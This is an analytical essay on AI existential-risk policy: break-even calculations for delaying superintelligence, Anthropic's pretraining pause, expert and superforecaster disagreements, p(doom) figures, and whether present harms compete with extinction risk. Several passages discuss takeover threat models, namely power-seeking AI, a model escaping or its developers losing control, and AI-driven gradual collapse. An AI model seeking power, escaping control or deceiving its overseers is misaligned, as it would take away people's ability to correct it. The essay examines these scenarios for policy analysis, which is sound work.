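Counting only people now alive greatly changes the result. Extinction would prevent later generations from being born, whereas deaths from old age during a delay for safety work would not. If the future would contain 100 times as many people as are alive today, and their lives count equally, a day's delay would break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.00002 percentage points. Thorstad calculates that a risk of 20% a century would give humanity a future of four centuries, and even that future would contain several times today's population. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that, if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower existential risk.

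Someone can also care about the future and still be willing to risk human extinction. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. On such a view, an AI that replaced humanity could be a success. Caring about the future therefore supports caution only if what one values about the future requires humanity to survive. Hendrycks's warning doesn't apply to Bostrom's calculation, which assigns no value to an AI that kills everyone.

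Hendrycks describes people who would be gambling with everyone else's lives, and the comparison with surgery is weakest on this point. The heart patient decides whether to risk his own life, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would be risking the lives of 8 billion people, most of whom it had never asked. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient does wrong even if the operation improves the patient's life expectancy.

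Bostrom's defenders could reply that people with fatal illnesses never consented to a ban on AI either. No policy will have everyone's consent, so requiring it would rule out every option. That seems right, but most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to develop a cure in time. The reply also doesn't show that a company may make the decision. It is a better argument for letting governments decide, after a public debate in which the sick and the old have a say.

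Such a debate would divide people by age and health, because some have much more to lose by waiting. With a launch risk of 20%, someone with a 10% chance of dying this year gains from a year's delay only if it lowers the risk by about eight percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old, whose chance of dying is 0.07%, gains from almost any delay that makes the launch safer. Bostrom accepts that the best date varies from person to person, and says people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier one.

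He argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off, as many methods of policy analysis do, would bring the launch forward. But it isn't obvious who the worst-off are. A five-year-old killed by a misaligned AI would have had a much shorter life than an 85-year-old who dies while waiting for a cure, so giving priority to people who have had the fewest years would favour waiting.

People now alive would also lose less by waiting if they could live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that if people were confident a medical advance would reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer launch, since most people now alive could expect to see it. In one of his scenarios, developers can first launch superintelligence in five years and the risk starts at 50%. If death rates then fell to those of a healthy 20-year-old without superintelligence,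 the best pause before launching would rise from about 16 months to more than six years.

Existing kinds of AI might help produce such an advance. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He nevertheless argues in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow down. He knows the harm a late cure can do, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years afterwards. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take time to reach people worldwide. But a superintelligence's treatments would presumably need some testing and distribution too, so the same delays weaken the case for launching early.

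### Where a pause should come

Bostrom concludes that in many cases developers should move quickly until they can launch a superintelligent system, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Before such a system exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can examine it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own research.

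In one scenario, the risk falls by 5% of its value a year during the five years before a launch becomes possible. It then falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the following year, before progress slows again. Those 16 months remove nearly half of the remaining risk, while the five years before them remove less than a quarter. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is about nine months. If developers could skip the first five years, they would do best to have the system ready immediately and then spend about 16 months making it safer.

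The recommendation depends on these rates, which are assumptions. It also requires companies to pause just when the system would be most valuable to them, with rivals perhaps close behind. Bostrom thinks leaders may have more control over how long this pause lasts than over when the technology arrives, which depends on technical difficulty and intense competition. He also says safety tests are useful only if leaders are willing to let the results affect deployment. The finished system would exist throughout the pause, so a thief might copy it or its developers might lose control of it.

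The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the pause to come much earlier. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for stopping AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence. If he is right, a 16-month pause at the end would be far too short. Forecasters also disagree about how soon the technology could arrive, and so about how much time remains for an earlier pause.

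### Anthropic's six weeks

One can apply the rule to an actual delay at Anthropic. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

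Lifland reports that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's modelling, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. Much of Anthropic's progress towards more capable systems continues because it has not stopped its other research and development.

Amodei also proposes a rule that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how far such waits would postpone superintelligence, using the AI Futures Project's model. If superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, and would be delayed by the same amount as dangerous capabilities, these measures would have the following costs:

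| Measure | Delay to advanced AI | Deaths in that time | Fall in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | 2–3 days | 340,000–510,000 | 0.004–0.006 points |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days | 6.3 million | 0.08 points |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days | 21 million | 0.27 points |
| One full year | 365 days | 62 million | 0.8 points |

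Attributing a full six weeks of deaths to Anthropic's decision gives about 7 million, which is at least 14 times too many. If the risk of extinction from AI is 10%, the delay has to remove less than a thousandth of that risk to prevent as many deaths, on average, as it causes. Better security for a single important model could plausibly reduce the risk by that much, but nobody can measure such a small change.

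But the delay may not make anything safer. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining some models and be about to spend the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. In that case, the pause would be an ordinary part of the company's schedule, with few drawbacks or benefits. Another commenter replied that using such a public statement as cover would be egregious, and that someone inside the company would probably expose it.

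Longer delays raise the same doubt. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock find that his proposals would not provide that much time, whether or not it would be enough. When AI companies temporarily changed pace earlier in the autumn, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the companies needed to use the extra time for serious preventative controls, "which still seem to be missing".

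The break-even rule doesn't assume that risk falls by itself. Amodei argues that the danger of building AI depends on how developers and governments act, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. A year in which companies do no useful safety work fails the test, however low the threshold. A pause can even increase the danger, for example if a less careful rival takes the lead, or if computing power accumulates and allows a sudden jump in capability when work resumes.

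## How forecasts of AI catastrophe change with the time horizon

The break-even rule requires an estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and when. Some forecasters' estimates for this century differ by a factor of more than 150. The most thorough attempt to explain this difference suggests that much of the disagreement is about timing.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how accurate those predictions are, made that attempt in April and May 2023. In 2022, it had held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events over short periods, estimated the likelihood of various threats to humanity. The experts' median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, the figure Saeri and colleagues mention. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*,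 gives the superforecasters' median as 0.38%.

For the follow-up, the institute recruited 22 people with strongly opposing views on AI and asked them to work out together what they disagreed about, a method known as adversarial collaboration. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and members of the effective altruism movement had recommended them, so they don't represent AI experts in general. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

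The institute published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025. These were the median answers:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
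| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Eight weeks of argument barely narrowed the gap between the sceptics' forecasts and the concerned group's, and many participants said the arguments were not what changed their forecasts. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well. But a commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's leading point, that humanity will avoid extinction only if many things go right.

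### Agreement about a thousand years

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years are much closer together. They also cover more kinds of disaster, because "severe harm" includes a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, as well as extinction. Converted to yearly averages with the formula for cumulative risk, the sceptics' 30% over 1,000 years is about 0.036%, and the concerned group's 20% by 2100 is about 0.29%. The averages aren't strictly comparable, since the first includes events that humanity could survive and recover from.

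Even so, neither group reasons like the fatalist. At a constant 0.29% a year, the risk would reach about 94% over a thousand years, but the concerned group's answer was 40%, even with the milder disasters included. They evidently expect most of the danger before 2100 and a sharp fall afterwards, as with a step risk. The sceptics spread the danger more evenly over the thousand years. If we ignore the difference between the events, both groups' figures imply a risk of 0.03% to 0.04% a year after 2100. In that case, the groups disagree almost entirely about the present century, which is also the only one that today's legislators can do much about.

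Suppose a policy could remove a tenth of the risk between now and 2100, and that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. On the concerned group's forecast, the policy would save 160 million lives in expectation. On the sceptics' forecast it would save about a million, which still justifies a cheap measure such as an audit. (Many of the sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high.) The disagreement matters more when the policy is a delay. If a year's delay must lower the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to make up for the people who die waiting, it would have to remove a twenty-fifth of the risk that the concerned group sees. The sceptics put the total risk at only 0.12%, so by their figures no year's delay could lower it enough. But people who don't expect AI to take over from humans until 2450 may also doubt that it would soon end death from disease, and in that case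 fewer people would die because of the delay.

The sceptics thought powerful AI slightly more likely by 2100 than the concerned group did, so doubt that it is possible doesn't explain their low figure for this century. Some of them argued that such AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

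These disagreements came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute also found the concerned group more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter thought this followed from their position, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that fails to persuade proven forecasters is probably not good enough. That is a fair warning, but history doesn't clearly favour the sceptics, because the mammal extinctions are also a precedent and the groups disagreed about which precedent AI resembles.

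### Probabilities without dates

In public, people more often give a single probability, known as "p(doom)", that AI will lead to catastrophe. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving believes there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI (Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*), but he gives no date. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

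Irving gives no date for his 50% forecast, so nobody can tell whether it implies more danger in the next ten years than Hubinger's, even though the number is five times as high. If the risk is spread evenly, 50% over the next decade is about 6.7% a year, while 50% over the next century is about 6.7% a decade, which is less than Hubinger's figure. A government would respond very differently to a 50% risk this decade than to a 50% risk this century.

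A probability is also hard to interpret unless the forecaster defines the outcome. Amodei told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters from which humanity would recover. The form of a question can also lead people to misread the answers. In a later panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as though it were the probability of rapid progress. According to a comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected the wording after criticism.

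The detail these forecasts most often omit is an assumption about policy. Suppose one forecaster thinks the risk is 20% without an international agreement on AI and 10% with one, and gives the agreement a 50% chance. A second forecaster thinks the risk is 15% either way. Both have a p(doom) of 15%, but the first has a very strong reason to support the agreement and the second has none. A legislator needs to know how much a bill would change the risk, and p(doom) combines that with a guess about whether the bill will pass.

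People who quote such numbers can reply that they never meant them as inputs to a calculation. According to Axios, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) defends rough guesses on two further grounds: researchers' answers disproved the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and governments have to guess how a technology will turn out whether they rush it or regulate it. These are good reasons to ask AI researchers for their estimates, and to take the subject seriously when many of them say 5% or 10%, but they don't help anyone choose between an audit this year and a treaty in ten years.

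Lohn would rather not rely on a single probability, because uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. He imagines someone who has seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. From those sides, a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But the person knows of only one star among the six sides, which gives a "belief" of 1/6, and can rule out only the two blank sides, which gives a "plausibility" of 4/6. Similarly, an expert who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 25% may have enough evidence for belief and plausibility both to be 25%, or so little that belief is 0.1% and plausibility is 99.7%.

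A legislator who asked an expert for both figures would learn how much evidence the expert has. But a range from 0.1% to 99.7% is compatible with both banning AI and ignoring the danger, so she would still need a best guess of the risk by a given date to compare bills.

### What surveys of researchers measure

The best-known figure for AI researchers' opinion, 5%, comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them by AI Impacts, a research project. In one version of its question, AI Impacts asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without giving a date. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high numbers.

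About a quarter of the respondents received a version of the question limited to the next hundred years. The median answer to each version was 5% or 10%, which AI Impacts considers a sign that the result is robust. The similarity may mean researchers expect nearly all the danger to fall within a century. It may also mean they chose a small round number to express moderate worry and gave little thought to dates, in which case the survey can't show how the risk is spread over time.

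Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. AI Impacts answers that its invitation didn't mention risk, that 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and that researchers who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%. This is strong evidence that a few worried activists didn't produce the result, but weaker evidence that 5% is accurate, since people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median as everyone else.

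Estimates can still depend heavily on who answers. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5% before the discussion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to a self-selected audience, partly to the passage of time, and partly to the word "unimpeded", which the organisers had added to the question. That word introduces an assumption about policy, which may have raised the estimates.

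The wording of survey questions also affects the dates forecasters give. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the same chance that every occupation would be automatable only by 2116. A year earlier, the first date had been 2060. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists these framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, which also tend to over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

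AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 with 1,580 researchers and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. As the title indicates, the expected dates have moved closer again, although the respondents hadn't seen the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a newer poll, this one of 241 AI models, and warns that their answers probably repeat published surveys of experts. If so, the answers add no evidence for the 10% figure.

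### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's short-run questions now have answers, though nobody can yet check its forecasts for 2100. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined 38 of the 172 questions. The forecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

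The experts and superforecasters underestimated some technologies, but both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They did far better than members of the public, but individually they failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who expects little change can score well on such questions until the year a catastrophe happens.

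The tournament's organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. But the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zbetween forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100. The comparison covered only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, so there may still be a connection. So far, though, short-run accuracy gives little reason to favour either the sceptics' 0.12% or the concerned group's 20%.

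The superforecasters' mistakes about AI count against any low estimate that depends on slow progress. Forecasters have since raised their expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as AI that outperforms skilled professionals at almost all non-physical work for a comparable cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it existed. If that happens, the superforecasters expected the agreement in 2047 and the experts in 2050. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts had.

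Even these forecasts may have been too cautious. The experts' median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

The collaboration's sceptics gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 but put the chance of existential catastrophe at only 0.12%, so an earlier arrival date would not by itself refute them. To change their minds, events would have to show something about what happens after such AI arrives. The answer to even the best question the participants found that would be settled by 2030 was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two sides. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far a group that proves right about AI in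 2030 should be trusted about 2100. Such a group would at least have earned some trust about the early 2030s, which is a long enough horizon for most of the laws that legislatures are now considering.

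## Whether present harms and existential risk compete for priority

A legislature has limited committee time and money for AI, so its members have to decide how much of each to spend on helping people AI is already harming and how much on the risk that AI will one day kill everyone. Some writers would prioritize present harms and others existential risk. Still others would manage the two together, or focus on making society more resilient to shocks of any kind.

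### Four answers

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, would address present harms first. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that AI was already doing harm and that constant talk of the end of the world had made matters worse. His main complaint, about money and power, is that whenever people warn that AI will kill everyone, investors put billions more into the companies building it. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, also gives priority to present harms.

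Present harms are a good target for policy because investigators can find the victims, work out what went wrong and check whether a remedy helped. Many of the victims also have little power to protect themselves. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), critics of work on existential risk object that it takes talent, funding and attention away from harms that fall disproportionately on marginalised communities.

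Yudkowsky and Soares, who call for a worldwide ban, put existential risk first. The usual reason is that extinction would kill 8 billion people and could not be reversed. Huw Price wants governments to deal with both kinds of danger, but his *Big Bang, Low Bar* gives a careful version of this argument. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In 1986 managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make seals fail on the space shuttle Challenger, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the real risk at about one in 100. For AI, Price suggests the standard of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk, so anyone who dismisses the danger has to be extremely sure of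 being right.

People who expect AI to seize control often argue that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that money would help him with many of his goals too, but he doesn't rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if AI systems would permanently disempower humanity to get power, and he finds that the leading arguments don't establish this. He concludes that justifying the present level of political concern would take a much better argument, and that doubts about distant threats may make other causes relatively more attractive.

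Some of Thorstad's evidence is weak. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer quickly, and it refused, but a model's answer doesn't show what a more powerful system would do. Still, he and Price can both be right, because they are considering different decisions. A small chance of extinction is enough to justify research and precautions that impose little burden, but a measure that would heavily burden living people, such as a long ban, needs stronger evidence.

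The scale of a risk alone doesn't settle its priority. If only people alive today count, a programme that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, so a programme that prevents 10,000 deaths for the same money is better. Counting future generations could reverse that, depending on how long humanity is likely to last, but a funder would still need to know what the money can achieve.

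Disagreement about the facts also explains much of a public exchange in autumn 2026 between Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. Alexander accused Pinker of promoting personal attacks on people who fear extinction, including the charge that they are insensitive to anyone worried about near-term risks. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) denied attacking him but maintained that most doom scenarios are preposterous. Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that each generation of AI has been more intelligent than the last, and that nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability.

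In his second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. The lower figure implies 1.6 billion expected deaths, which would outweigh almost any present harm. If Pinker is right, much of the effort to prevent extinction is wasted. The two could agree on how to weigh a small chance of a huge loss and still set opposite priorities.

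Other writers think governments don't have to choose. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, point out that large companies routinely manage very different dangers at once. A chemical manufacturer might clean up spills this year while preparing to change its business, because its dependence on carbon threatens the whole company over the longer run. For AI, Sætra and Danaher suggest plotting each danger by likelihood and impact, then choosing whether to tolerate it, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. The effort should be proportionate to each danger, so governments wouldn't necessarily spend equally on short- and long-term risks.

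They acknowledge that some critics would refuse to fill in such a grid. Deciding which dangers to count is partly political, and a critic who thinks extinction is a fantasy may not want it on the grid. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest getting around this with an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law in which people support the same practical measure for different reasons. Such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. Similarly, one legislator might vote for audits to prevent discrimination and another to prevent an AI takeover.

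Stix and Maas also argue that a divided field loses influence. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in the early 2000s and may have missed a chance to shape policy, while scientists who united against anti-missile systems helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. A few selected cases can't show that unity made the difference, especially since the United States and the Soviet Union had their own reasons to sign. But officials find it easier to ignore experts who contradict one another in public.

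The fourth answer is resilience. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. They prefer policies that would help across a wide range of forecasts, and they would put much of the defence outside the AI model. For example, an email filter stops a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. This approach avoids much of the argument about probabilities, but not all of it. Resilience works only if somebody is left who can recover, so anyone who thinks a sudden takeover by superintelligence is likely will also want to prevent it.

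### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

Part of this dispute is about motives. The writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the AI industry. According to one version of this theory, companies talk about extinction to draw newspaper coverage away from plagiarism and water use. Alexander responds to this theory in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cites the survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 10% or more. He also points out that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry.

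This is good evidence that the fear is sincere. But Marcus objects to the effects of the warnings, and a sincere warning can still attract investors and take up space in a newspaper.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how warnings about existential risk from AI affect what the public worries about. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, to keep the writing consistent across groups.

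Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. These are the effects of reading the existential headlines, compared with reading none:

| What participants rated | February: 3,000 people, US | May: 3,000 people, US and UK | June: 4,800 people, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
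| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

"Not significant" here means that the effect could easily be due to chance after allowing for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three experiments. The headlines about existential risk clearly made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they didn't consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. Participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

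Only one result supports the distraction theory, a 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harm. After correction for multiple tests, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. It was probably due to chance, though the article's title is a little stronger than the mixed findings on impact justify.

The experiments also bear on an older argument of Pinker's. In an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he wrote that moaning about doom would not make the world safer. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) summarises his fear that a "drumbeat of doom" would teach people to eat, drink and be merry, and to neglect near-term problems. Warnings about extinction would then cause fatalism. Hoes and Gilardi's participants stayed concerned about near-term problems, but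 they had read only five headlines. Years of such headlines might have a different effect, and people can remain concerned about a problem while concluding that nothing they do will help.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the experiments to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets them more accurately, as evidence against distraction in the minds of individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Participants could rate every danger highly without giving anything up. A foundation can't give the same million dollars to both a laboratory and a legal clinic, and a committee can't spend the same hour on both superintelligence and chatbots and children. The experiments also fixed what each group read, so they couldn't show how often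 an editor drops a story about biased software to make room for one about extinction.

Some critics worry that concern about existential risk diverts attention from present AI harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee said apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. Thorstad mentions that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, received over $600 million. But this shows diversion only if the donors would otherwise have given the money to work on present AI harms, and some might have given it to malaria charities or kept it. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same funders, committees and newspapers over time and see whether they did less about present AI harms as they did more about extinction.

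Attention to present harms can also distract from existential risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, note that some writers thought governments' narrow focus on COVID-19 had drawn attention away from climate change and nuclear proliferation. Urgent problems with visible victims usually have a political advantage, so people who fear extinction also have reason to worry that the risk will be neglected.

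Campaigns about present harms and existential risk may even help each other. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people to check this. If they are right, someone who cares only about extinction might still do well to campaign about present harms, though people who want safer chatbots won't necessarily support limits on superintelligence.

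Among researchers, the more common problem seems to be that the two sides ignore each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics, which mostly studies present injustice and harm, and half from AI safety, which mostly tries to anticipate dangers from more capable systems. They used an AI model to judge how each paper dealt with the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged from it and only 32 papers as openly hostile. Many of the disengaged papers may have had no reason to mention the other field, since a paper on making credit scores fairer, for example, can be useful without discussing extinction. Still, the figure suggests that the quarrels reported in newspapers don't represent what most researchers do.

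### How present harms could lead to an existential catastrophe

Present harms and existential risk would be easier to rank if they had nothing to do with each other. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh argues that they may be stages of the same process. On the "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock that it would once have survived. She illustrates this with a story set in 2040, which runs roughly as follows:

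1. For years, AI-made propaganda erodes trust, automated trading makes markets less stable, and insecure household devices give hackers more ways to attack.
2. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents.
3. The blackouts crash the weakened markets, and riots break out.
4. People no longer know what to believe, so governments can't restore order or coordinate a response.
5. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation collapses beyond recovery.

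The chain could break at any point. Grid operators could isolate the damage or restore power within days. Exchanges could suspend trading, and governments could reach people by radio. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, but in her story the overall trend is towards greater fragility.

The last step is the hardest to believe. She acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, but argues that the modern world is so interconnected that a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. That explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. Interconnected regions can also help each other, and the survivors of even a terrible war could rebuild over centuries. For the loss to be final, the wars would probably have to involve something like nuclear winter or an engineered plague. The slow loss of control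 to AI systems is a more plausible accumulative route to a permanent collapse, because those systems might prevent people from recovering.

Suppose, for illustration, that society is already as fragile as in step 1, that steps 2, 3 and 4 each have a 50% chance of following from the step before, and that step 5 has a 1% chance. The chance of the whole sequence is then one in 800, and halving the chance of any single step halves the total. An electricity regulator who made the attack half as likely would therefore reduce this danger as much as a diplomat who made the final collapse half as likely. The regulator's work would also prevent ordinary blackouts. The diplomat's work might still be worth more overall, since it would help with wars that start for other reasons.

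Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a more modest claim than Kasirzadeh. They describe current AI as a possible existential risk factor, meaning something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or weakens humanity's response to one, without being one itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to use nuclear or biological weapons. In one of their cases, social media algorithms spread false claims about a disease, so fewer people trust the authorities or accept vaccines, and a pandemic becomes harder to stop. In another, competition between countries leads developers to cut corners on safety, and they are still doing so when somebody builds a far more powerful system.

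Even a small risk factor can matter. If distrust spread by AI raised the risk from engineered pandemics from Ord's estimate of 3% to 3.3%, the increase alone would be 30 times his figure for all natural risks combined. Nobody has measured whether the effect is anywhere near that large, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present the connection as a hypothesis.

Kasirzadeh accepts that many social risks have no existential implications. An unfair hiring program deserves a remedy because it wrongs the applicants, and it would be a mistake to delay that remedy until someone had linked their case to existential risk.

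### Which measures help with which danger

| Measure | Present harms | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Helps regulators find and correct faults | Can reveal early signs of deception or loss of control |
| Security at AI companies | Protects users' data and makes criminal misuse harder | Makes it harder to steal a dangerous model, or for a model to escape |
| Outside audits | Check products and compliance with the law | Check dangerous capabilities and safeguards |
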